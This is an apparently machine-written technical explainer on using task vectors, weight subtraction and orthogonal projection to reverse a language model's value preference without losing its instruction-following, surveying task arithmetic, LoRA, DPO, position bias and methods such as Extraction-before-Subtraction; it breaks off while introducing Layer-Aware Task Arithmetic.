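# Using task vectors and orthogonalisation to separate a language model's value preference from its instruction-following ability

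## Model weights as vectors, and what a value trade-off is

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller body of examples, to give it a particular skill, tone or set of priorities. Since 2022 researchers have also edited weights directly, by taking the change that fine-tuning made and adding, scaling or subtracting it without further training. If a change made a model put honesty first, subtracting it from the original model might make that model put honesty last.

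In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) fine-tuned small versions of Llama 3.2, an openly available family of models from Meta, on short moral dilemmas until each model reliably chose one value over another, for instance honesty over justice. To get the reverse preference without new training, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, flipped its sign, and added it to the original weights. When asked to answer with a single letter, A or B, the edited model gave what they call "invalid and garbage responses" instead of switching to justice.

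The original model followed the answer instructions poorly and tended to pick whichever option came first. Their explanation is that fine-tuning taught it both how to reply properly and which reply to prefer, so subtracting the whole weight change undid both. To fix this, they estimate the part of the change that carries instruction-following, remove it by a projection, and subtract only what remains.

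### Weights as one long vector

A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector with one entry per weight. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, this vector has about a billion entries. If θ0 is the base model's vector and θ is the fine-tuned model's, the task vector is the difference, Δ = θ − θ0. Geometrically, θ0 and θ are points in a space with one dimension per weight, and Δ is the arrow from θ0 to θ.

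Two models fine-tuned from the same base give two task vectors with matching entries, so entry number 5,000 refers to the same connection in both. This makes it meaningful to add or average the vectors, but the resulting model isn't guaranteed to work. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so subtracting a task vector need not produce the opposite behaviour.

The simplest way to produce such an arrow is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives each successive piece of the output a higher probability. In the dilemma experiments, the input is a dilemma and the output is one letter. An example whose right answer is B therefore makes the model more likely to choose B over A and also more likely to answer with a letter at all, and the training signal doesn't distinguish these two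 effects.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, works from pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers. DPO needs an input x, a preferred answer y⁺, a rejected answer y⁻, and a frozen reference copy of the model. Training lowers this loss:

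−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each update.

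When the two answers are just "A" and "B", both are in the right format. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, so unlike supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't directly train the model to answer with a letter. The format may still improve as a side effect.

Both kinds of training can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs less. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and learns a change BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The narrow dimension, r, is the rank, and it limits the number of independent directions in which the change can act. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million entries; with r = 4, B and A together have 16,384. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, one can store W0 + BA, which runs as fast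 as the original model, and subtract BA to recover the original weights. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

In practice, the change is scaled by a factor of α/r. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out that the scaled product (α/r)BA equals the fine-tuned matrix minus the original one, so it is that matrix's part of the task vector. The arithmetic has to use the product, because doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same, which makes comparing or averaging the factors separately meaningless. In Agarwal and Choudhury's models, LoRA changes only three kinds of matrix in the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another), so the task vector is zero everywhere else.

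A low-rank change is small only relative to the full model. A LoRA change to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still has more than 16 million trainable parameters, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### Dot product, cosine and projection

The method needs only a little geometry, and it is the same in two dimensions as in a billion.

The dot product of two vectors u and v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector, written |v|, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|). It depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

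Projection splits u into a part that lies along v and a part at right angles to it. The part along v is (u·v / v·v) v. Take it away and what remains is

u − (u·v / v·v) v

Take u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 1). The dot product is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, and v·v is 5, so the part of u along v is 2v, or (4, 2). The remainder is (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2). Its dot product with v is −2 + 2 = 0, so it is at right angles to v. The cosine of the angle between u and v is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89, so the angle is roughly 27 degrees.

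Suppose u is everything the model learned from fine-tuning and v is the direction of answering properly. Subtracting all of u also moves the model backwards along v by twice the length of v, which is the failure Agarwal and Choudhury describe. Subtracting only (−1, 2) does not move the model along v.

The example leaves out some complications. Someone has to supply v, and the formula removes whatever v contains, whether or not that is instruction-following. Two weight changes can also interfere when the network runs, even if they are perpendicular. Finally, unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. Two directions picked at random in n dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√n in size, or 0.001 when n is one million.

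### Value trade-offs and stances

A value trade-off is a choice in which serving one value means giving up some of another. Moral dilemmas, as philosophers define them, are stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a dilemma is required to do each of two actions but cannot do both. Antigone, for example, ought to bury her brother and ought to obey the ruler who forbids it. Research on language models mostly uses milder cases. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate principles conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

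Agarwal and Choudhury define a stance as an ordering of values, which settles conflicts between them in advance. They define a dilemma as a story with a question, a list of possible actions, and a stance that determines which action is correct. In their sample dilemma, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework, and can either tell the parents or keep the secret so the sibling has a chance to improve. Telling is correct if the stance ranks honesty first, and keeping the secret is correct under the opposite stance. The paper is inconsistent about the competing value, which is fairness to the sibling in the story but autonomy in the note on the answers.

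A fixed ordering of values is a very strong commitment as a moral view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes James Griffin's idea of "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A model that always picks the honest option behaves as if honesty trumped justice, whether the lie concerns homework or a murder trial. Few people hold such a view, but a fixed ordering is convenient for an experiment because it gives every dilemma a correct answer.

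It also means that the model only has to recognise the honest option and choose it, without weighing anything. A model with the opposite stance has to recognise the same option but choose the other one, which is one reason to hope that a small edit could change one stance into the other.

### Two options and the order they come in

Models are given only two options because they choose a middle option when one is available. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose the "Balanced" option 100% of the time when it stood between a selfish and a generous one, so the researchers switched to forced choices. Forced choices are less realistic, because they can't record a compromise or a reframing of the problem. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes experiments in which people faced either the usual two options or four,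 with those two added.

With two options, random guessing scores 50% on average, so a score of 50% indicates no net preference. A model with 10% accuracy on honesty over justice follows justice 90% of the time, so its low score reflects a preference for justice rather than ignorance. The smaller the test, the further a score must be from 50% to distinguish it from guessing. About 95% of the time, random guessing will score between 45% and 55% on 400 dilemmas, but between roughly 30% and 70% on 20 dilemmas.

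The bigger threat is position bias, a model's tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured it on ordinary four-option exam questions. They put the right answer first in every question, then second in every question, and so on, and took the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a model about as small as the Llamas above, the gap was 15.3 points, rising to 56.9 when the prompt included five worked examples. For the much larger GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points without the examples and 2.2 with them. Letting the small model reason before answering cut its gap to 5.1 points, but it can't do that when it must answer with a single letter.

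Some of this bias comes from the letter rather than the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that moving every right answer to A raised one Llama model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. When they removed the letters and had models choose among the answers' text, most of the bias usually went away. Shuffling the letters had little effect. The distinction hardly matters for a test of values, because A is always first in the usual layout.

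Experimenters need to randomise the order of the options in both training and testing. If the honest option always came first, a model could score 100% by learning to answer "A" without reading the story. An edit that turned "answer A" into "answer B" would then look like a perfect reversal from honesty to justice. With random order, a model that always answers "A" scores 50% under either stance. Agarwal and Choudhury randomise the order.

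Randomising the order of the options keeps position bias from looking like a preference across the whole test, but the bias remains on any single dilemma. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five widely used models which of two moral violations was worse, then asked again with the order reversed. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, the reversal changed the model's ranking of moral principles or the points at which its choices failed to form a ranking. Averaging may also produce a preference that the model doesn't show on any individual set. After averaging over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking, but Wasson and colleagues note that for three of those four, it matched none of the model's rankings on individual sets.

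A better design presents every dilemma with the options in both orders. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives formulas for separating a model's stance from its position bias in such pairs. Let p₁ be the probability that the model picks the honest option when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Then p₁ + p₂ − 1 estimates the stance, and p₁ − p₂ estimates the position bias. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.7, the stance is 0.6 and the position bias is 0.2. A model that always picks the first option has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so its stance is 0 and its position bias is 1. Huang applied this kind of design to ten frontier models in 23 configurations and found some bias in every one, towards a position, a word, a label or the affirmative verdict.

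### Weights and activations

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each answer, differ with every input. Researchers look for values in both. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, for example, Che and Wu (2026) use activations to read off which of two conflicting values a model is favouring. They also pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in a chosen direction, which shifted its trade-offs the intended way on all eight value pairs they evaluated.

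Editing weights and pushing activations, usually called steering, are related. A layer turns an activation h into Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b a constant vector. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts both edits into one formula. Fine-tuning with LoRA replaces W by W + ΔW, which adds a term ΔW·h that depends on the input, while plain steering adds the same vector for every input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes of the two kinds have closely related effects, but also that each can produce functions the other can't. Finding an honesty direction in activations therefore gives some reason to hope for one in the weights, but doesn't show that one exists.

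Xu and colleagues also separate a model's preference from what they call utility, its ability to produce a coherent answer in the requested form. For both weight edits and steering, they found that utility peaked near zero edit strength and fell as the edit grew in either direction. Agarwal and Choudhury believe full reversal produced garbage responses because it reversed instruction-following. Given this result, it may instead have failed because it pushed the model far in a direction where no training had kept its answers coherent. Distance alone can't be the reason, since the fine-tuned model is just as far from the base model in the opposite direction and answers well, but the failure by itself doesn't show which explanation is right.

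## 2022 to 2026: task vectors, and when subtracting one forgets or reverses a behaviour

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave task vectors their name and showed how much one can do by adding and subtracting them. A task in their sense is only a dataset and a loss function, so choosing honesty over justice counts as a task just as reading handwritten digits does. (Research on how models learn from examples in a prompt also uses the term "task vector", for an unrelated quantity in the activations.)

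### Negation, addition and analogy

Every edit they tried has the form

θ_new = θ0 + λΔ_new

where Δ_new is some combination of task vectors and the scaling term λ sets how far to move. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 the base model. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out validation examples. The edit therefore needs no further training, but it does need some labelled examples to choose λ.

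They studied three ways to make Δ_new:

- Negation uses −Δ. It moves the model away from its fine-tuned version, along the same line but on the far side of the base model.
- Addition uses Δ1 + Δ2 + …, to get one model that can do several tasks.
- Analogy uses Δ_C + (Δ_B − Δ_A). If A is to B as C is to D, the result should help with task D.

In "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", addition worked well on image classifiers. With two task vectors added, the model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and with eight it kept 91.2%. The gains from analogy were smaller. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews, the method takes a vector trained on labelled Amazon reviews, adds one trained on plain Yelp text and subtracts one trained on plain Amazon text. The smallest of the three language models tested reached 89.9% accuracy this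 way, compared with 88.6% when trained only on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1% when trained on labelled Yelp reviews. Scaling the labelled vector separately from the plain-text ones gave better results, so this edit already had two scaling terms, as Agarwal and Choudhury's does.

### What subtraction did to CLIP and GPT-2

Negation, which means subtracting a task vector, is the important operation for a value stance. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of land in satellite pictures. For each task, they subtracted the task vector, then measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs used as a control.

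They also tested it on GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Fine-tuning the model on highly toxic online comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. An automatic classifier judged a thousand outputs for toxicity. As a control, they measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word.

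The table gives their results for the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and for GPT-2 Large.

| Edit | CLIP, target tasks | CLIP, ImageNet | GPT-2, toxic outputs | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
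| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtracting task vectors lowered CLIP's accuracy by 45.8 points on the target tasks but by only 2.6 on ImageNet. A random vector, matched in size layer by layer, lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but target accuracy by only 3.9 points. The drop on the target tasks therefore came from the direction of the task vector rather than from how far it moved the weights.

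Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target examples, removed toxic outputs completely, but it raised perplexity above ten billion and the model could no longer produce language. It would have ranked first if only toxicity had been measured. Tests of value preference have the same problem, because a model that no longer picks the honest option may have switched to the just option or may have stopped giving usable answers.

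Another GPT-2 baseline, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, left 1.8% of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting the bad behaviour seemed to work better than training on good behaviour, but the difference, 8 toxic outputs in a thousand against 18, is only about two standard errors.

Negation also works when fine-tuning changes only a few matrices. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the CLIP test with LoRA changes to the attention layers alone, a set-up similar to that of the dilemma experiments. Subtraction lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy from 64.5% to 22.2% on the target tasks, and from 77.4% to 75.8% on ImageNet.

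### The angles between task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's task vectors and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal, except those for similar tasks. The vectors for two digit datasets resembled each other and the vector for traffic signs, which often contain digits. The vectors for two satellite image datasets were also similar. The researchers speculated that near-orthogonality lets task vectors be added without much interference.

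With so many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The exceptions are more informative because they suggest that the angle reflects what two tasks share. Liu and colleagues also found high similarity between several pairs of vectors from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, so near-right angles aren't universal.

None of these measurements is enough to predict the angle between the task vectors of two models trained on opposite stances. Training on the same dilemmas in the same format should make the vectors similar, but every label differs, which should push them apart.

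### Why the arithmetic can work at all

The shared starting point is part of the explanation. The n hidden units in a network layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections are adjusted to match. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly have different orderings, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning from a common base avoids this, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the base model.

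Models with a common base also tend to lie in the same region of low loss, so the points on the straight line between them, including their averages, usually work well too. Subtraction gives the point θ0 − λΔ, which lies beyond the base model, on the side away from the fine-tuned one. Good performance between the two models doesn't guarantee good performance there.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a more specific condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. For two tasks, the condition implies:

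- f(x; θ0 + α1Δ1 + α2Δ2) = f(x; θ0 + α1Δ1) when x belongs to task 1
- f(x; θ0 + α1Δ1 + α2Δ2) = f(x; θ0 + α2Δ2) when x belongs to task 2
- f(x; θ0 + α1Δ1 + α2Δ2) = f(x; θ0) for any other x

In a perfectly disentangled model, each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. If CLIP were such a model, subtracting its digit vector would change how it reads digits but not its answers about cars.

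Earlier researchers had suspected a simpler reason, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them:

f(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + Δ·∇f(x; θ0)

Here ∇f(x; θ0) is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP's fine-tuning is linear by putting ordinary task vectors into the linear formula. If it were linear, the formula should have been about as accurate as the real network. With all eight vectors added, the smallest CLIP model had an average accuracy of 57.1% under the formula, compared with 71.4% for the real network, so CLIP's fine-tuning is not linear.

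The linear version was nevertheless better at forgetting. Subtraction reduced its accuracy on the target task to 14.8%, compared with 24.0% for the real network. When they fine-tuned the linear version from the start, accuracy fell to 10.9%. They attribute this to the linear version's better disentanglement, which allows more of a vector to be subtracted before accuracy on the control task drops.

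Disentanglement error is how often a model's prediction for one task changes when a second task's vector is added. For CLIP, this error was small near the base model and grew once both vectors were scaled by more than 1. Disentanglement also depended on pre-training. Starting from random weights, the smallest model could learn single tasks to an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about what it had scored before any training. How pre-training produces disentanglement is still an open question, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

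In 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that disentanglement follows if each task relies on its own features inside the network, with no overlap. Their proof assumes the linear approximation, and they acknowledge that real models rarely separate features this cleanly. To strengthen disentanglement, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with one another. In the LoRA test above, the penalty lowered target accuracy after subtraction from 22.2% to 13.9%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points.

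In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) treat interference as drift, which occurs when adding one task's vector changes the network's internal representation of another task's inputs. Under the linear approximation, the drift depends on the new vector and on a matrix that can be computed in advance from the old task's data. Their training penalty uses a compressed version of that matrix, so training the new vector doesn't require the old data.

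Disentanglement is of little help in analysing opposite stances, though, because its definition requires tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and an opposed pair uses exactly the same dilemmas. The definition also doesn't specify what a model will do on the target inputs when one subtracts a vector, only that a disentangled model will keep its other skills. On the target inputs, the model might guess, give the opposite answer or produce nonsense.

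### Task vectors as gradients

A second account starts from how training works. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss L, by an amount set by the learning rate η. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, point out that if a model takes one such step, computed on the whole dataset at once, then its task vector is exactly

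Δ = −η∇L(θ0)

Adding the vectors of several tasks is then the same as taking one training step on all of them together. With more passes through the data, the match is only approximate, and the error grows with the square of the learning rate. In experiments on seven image datasets, the gradients from the first five passes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first. Adding vectors taken after a single pass worked about as well as adding vectors taken after full training.

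For subtraction, the formula gives θ0 − λΔ = θ0 + λη∇L(θ0), which is one step of gradient ascent. The gradient ascent baseline ruined both CLIP and GPT-2. Subtraction probably avoids this because it moves the weights once in a fixed direction, by a distance chosen using validation examples, whereas repeated ascent computes a new gradient after every step and can keep raising the loss without limit.

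The gradient account also gives a reason to expect a reversal when a model has only two possible answers. Let s be the model's score for the honest option minus its score for the just one, so that it picks the honest option with probability p = σ(s). The two stances have these losses and gradients on a single dilemma:

- honesty first: the loss is −log p, with gradient −(1 − p)∇s
- justice first: the loss is −log(1 − p), with gradient p∇s

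The gradients point in opposite directions. If the base model has no preference, so that p is ½ on every dilemma, they are also the same length, and the task vectors after one step are negatives of each other. Subtracting the honesty vector would then be the same as training for justice.

Supervised fine-tuning on either stance lowers the scores of the many thousands of possible outputs other than the letters A and B. This part of the training step has the same sign for both stances. Subtraction reverses it too, making answers other than A or B more likely. This calculation fits Agarwal and Choudhury's explanation for their garbage responses. DPO's first step has no such shared part.

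All of this is exact only for one step of plain gradient descent. In practice, developers train on small random batches with optimisers that adjust the step size. Crisostomi (2026) notes in *Model Merging* that, with noise, momentum and adaptive step sizes, terms that cancel in the proof no longer cancel, and that a single large step is reliable only close to the starting point. Zhou and colleagues' explicit error bound covers simple feed-forward networks but not transformers, which current language models use.

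### Forgetting is not reversal

When each dilemma has two options, forgetting is easy to tell from reversal by the score. Suppose a fine-tuned model picks the honest option in 95% of dilemmas. That rate should fall to about 50% if an edit makes the model forget the stance, and to about 5% if the edit reverses it.

The 2022 experiments couldn't show a reversal of this kind. Most of CLIP's tasks have many classes, so there is no single opposite answer for the model to switch to. Toxicity does have an opposite, but GPT-2's outputs were non-toxic 95.2% of the time before the edit. Subtraction made this default behaviour more common, which is easier than reversing a preference.

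Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, ran an experiment in which either outcome was possible. They used Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green, and fine-tuned an image model to label each digit as odd or even. Colour served as a clue, and they controlled how reliable it was. They made one task whose performance they wanted to keep and another that they wanted the model to lose, and built

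θ0 + Δ_keep + λΔ_lose

They tried values of λ from −1 to 2 and kept the one with the largest gap between the two accuracies. In the task to keep, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. The task to lose had three versions. In the irrelevant version, colour was unrelated to the label. In the aligned version, 90% of odd digits were red, and in the contradictory version, 95% of odd digits were green.

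| Task to lose | Similarity of the two models' outputs | Best λ | Accuracy, task to keep | Accuracy, task to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |

The model forgot the irrelevant task, scoring at chance, and reversed its behaviour on the contradictory task, answering wrongly 95% of the time. On the aligned task, no value of λ lowered one accuracy while preserving the other.

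It is less clear that subtraction caused the reversal, because the edited model also contains the vector for the task to keep. A model that had learned only the rule "red means odd" would score 95% on the task to keep, 50% on the irrelevant task, 90% on the aligned one and 5% on the contradictory one. These are almost exactly the numbers in the table. In the aligned case λ was 0, so the edited model contained only the vector for the task to keep, and its scores still fit the colour rule. Li and colleagues also report good results on the contradictory task for any λ of zero or below, and at zero nothing is subtracted.

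The 4.97% therefore shows that an edited model can consistently apply the opposite of a rule, but that opposite may have come from the added vector. A cleaner test would only subtract the contradictory vector from the base model. Full reversal of a stance is such a test, and it produced garbage on Llama.

Another of their experiments provides slightly better evidence for subtraction. In the target task, 90% of odd digits were red. They had one vector from a similar task, with 85% red, and one from a nearly opposite task, with 5% red. The best combination was 1.2 times the similar vector minus 0.6 times the opposite one, which scored 91.74%. The similar vector alone scored 88.10%, and training on the target task itself gave 92.21%. Subtracting the opposite vector probably helped, although they had also scaled up the similar one.

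### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues back up the experiment with a proof. In their mathematical model, every input is a list of tokens, and its label depends on whether a certain pattern or its negative appears more often. The dot product of the two tasks' patterns tells whether the tasks are aligned, irrelevant or contradictory. The theorem says when the combined model will have a low error on the task to keep and a high error on the task to lose:

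- For irrelevant tasks, λ must be zero or negative.
- For contradictory tasks, λ must be negative but not too large in size, with a limit that depends on how strongly the tasks conflict.
- For aligned tasks, a suitable λ exists only if the alignment isn't too strong.

The proof is for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained to give one of two labels. The result also holds for rank-one approximations of the weight changes, which is encouraging for edits made with LoRA. However, the theorem only guarantees a high error. Both random guessing and a complete reversal satisfy it, so it doesn't predict the 4.97%.

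They also tried subtraction on a real language model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5. They trained it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With LoRA, it fell by 36%, 24% and 14%. Forgetting spread to the similar book and, to a lesser extent, to the unrelated one. The test can't show a reversal, because reproducing a book has no opposite.

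### What a flipped stance requires

To count as having the opposite stance, the edited model must choose the just option in most dilemmas. The edit must therefore reverse the model's preference for honesty, because forgetting that preference would not make it favour justice.

The linear approximation helps to show when subtraction could deliver one. On any dilemma, the score difference s after the edit would be roughly

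s(θ0) − λΔ·∇s(θ0)

Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to the score difference. If the base model starts at 0.2, close to indifferent, subtracting the whole vector brings it to −2.8 and the stance flips. If it starts at 4, the same edit brings it to 1 and the model still prefers honesty. One could try a larger λ, but disentanglement gets worse as the scaling terms grow. Xu and colleagues also found that strong edits in either direction make a model's answers less coherent.

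Subtraction can also damage the abilities that a reversal depends on. As the Harry Potter test illustrates, removing one thing tends to damage whatever is most closely aligned with it. For an honesty stance, that includes reading the dilemma, recognising the honest option and replying with an option's letter. An edit can damage all of these abilities and still count as successful forgetting, but reversing the stance requires them all. This is a reason to split the task vector first and subtract only the part that carries the preference.

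## 2023 to 2025: separating general ability from the trait to be removed

Three papers from these years describe attempts to separate general ability from an unwanted trait, such as lying or toxicity. They share the observation that fine-tuning a model to have a particular trait also exercises its ordinary abilities. To lie convincingly, a model has to understand the question, stay on topic and write fluent sentences, so its task vector contains these abilities along with the lying. The papers differ mainly in how they find the part of the vector that carries general ability.

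### Extraction-before-Subtraction

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, wanted to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more truthful and less toxic. (This is not the Hu who introduced LoRA.) They trained two LoRA changes to the same model. The "expert" learned from ordinary instructions and good answers. The "anti-expert" learned from the same instructions, but with answers that ChatGPT had been told to make subtly false while still seeming correct. They then wanted to improve the expert by subtraction. Earlier researchers had subtracted the whole anti-expert, scaled by a factor λ.

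Extraction-before-Subtraction works on one row of a weight matrix at a time. Let v⁺ be a row of the expert's weight change and v⁻ the same row of the anti-expert's.

1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum, v° = v⁺/|v⁺| + v⁻/|v⁻|, points halfway between the two rows and stands for general ability.
2. Project v⁻ onto v° and take the result away from v⁻. The remainder, e, is at right angles to v° and stands for the trait to be removed.
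3. Replace the expert's row with v⁺ − λe.

Suppose v⁺ is (4, 3) and v⁻ is (4, −3), so the two have the same first entry but opposite second entries. The scaled rows are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and their sum is (1.6, 0). The part of v⁻ along this sum is (4, 0), which leaves e = (0, −3). With λ = 1, the new row is (4, 6). Direct subtraction would give (0, 6), removing the first entry that the two shared.

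The same thing happens whenever the rows are equally long. Write s for their average and d for half their difference, so that v⁺ = s + d and v⁻ = s − d. Then:

- direct subtraction gives (1 − λ)s + (1 + λ)d
- Extraction-before-Subtraction gives s + (1 + λ)d

Both edits push equally hard away from the anti-expert, but direct subtraction also shrinks the shared part and removes it at λ = 1. When the rows have unequal lengths, the algebra is more complicated, but the expert's part along v° still does not change.

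This fits what Hu and colleagues saw in the models' text, where direct subtraction above λ = 0.6 caused repetition. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the unedited expert answered that the tortoise is. Direct subtraction at λ = 0.6 gave the same wrong answer, followed by several near-identical sentences about the tortoise's shell. At λ = 1.0 it gave a string of one-line answers that alternated between the two animals. Their own method at λ = 1.0 produced a heavily hedged answer, but it was in normal prose and correctly identified the hare as generally faster.

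The table gives their results for the expert trained on Alpaca-GPT4, a standard set of instructions. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its "mc1" score is the share of questions on which the model gives the one true option the highest probability. ChatGPT judged whether the model's written answers were true. The toxicity column is for a different anti-expert, trained to produce toxic comments.

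| Model | TruthfulQA, mc1 | Written answers judged true | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 33.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Anti-expert | 25.8% | 8.1% | 49.0% |
| Direct subtraction, best λ | 33.5% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, λ = 1 | 35.0% | 33.7% | 9.0% |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, best λ | 36.0% | 34.6% | 6.0% |

The method does slightly better in every column. On TruthfulQA, its lead of 2.5 points is about 20 of 817 questions. The toxicity test had only 200 prompts, and the difference between 12 toxic responses and 20 could be chance. Hu and colleagues also seem to have picked the best λ by its score on the benchmark itself, which would inflate both methods' scores.

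Their other experiments are less encouraging. With an expert trained on another set of instructions, WizardLM, mc1 was 31.3% before editing, 32.4% after direct subtraction and 32.7% with their method at λ = 1. The share of written answers that were true barely changed. On a different model, OPT-6.7B, direct subtraction did slightly better on TruthfulQA and clearly better on a second test, which measures made-up answers, but their method left fewer toxic responses.

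General ability survived both direct subtraction and subtraction with separation. Averaged over tests of knowledge, school mathematics and reasoning, the expert scored 25.1, the directly edited model 25.2, and the model edited with separation 24.6 at λ = 1. However, direct subtraction used a λ of only 0.2, because the model couldn't tolerate much more. Separation seems to allow stronger subtraction before the text becomes incoherent.

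The edited weight change still fits into LoRA's two thin matrices if one allows a somewhat higher rank, though Hu and colleagues worry that it may not. Each new row is a multiple of the expert's row minus a multiple of the anti-expert's. Multiplying the rows of a matrix by different numbers can't raise its rank, and the expert's and anti-expert's changes each have rank 16, so the edited change has rank 32 at most.

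### Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic

An anti-expert is one way to find out what a task vector shares with ordinary training. Using existing models is another, and it takes less compute. Developers often publish both a raw model, which only continues text, and a version trained to follow instructions. The difference between the two models' weights is an instruction vector.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, built their method on it. They start with three models: the raw one, the instruction-tuned one, and one that somebody has fine-tuned further for a task such as mathematics. These give three vectors:

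- the instruction vector, τ_instr = θ_instruct − θ_raw
- the complex vector, τ_comp = θ_task − θ_raw
- the task vector, τ = θ_task − θ_instruct

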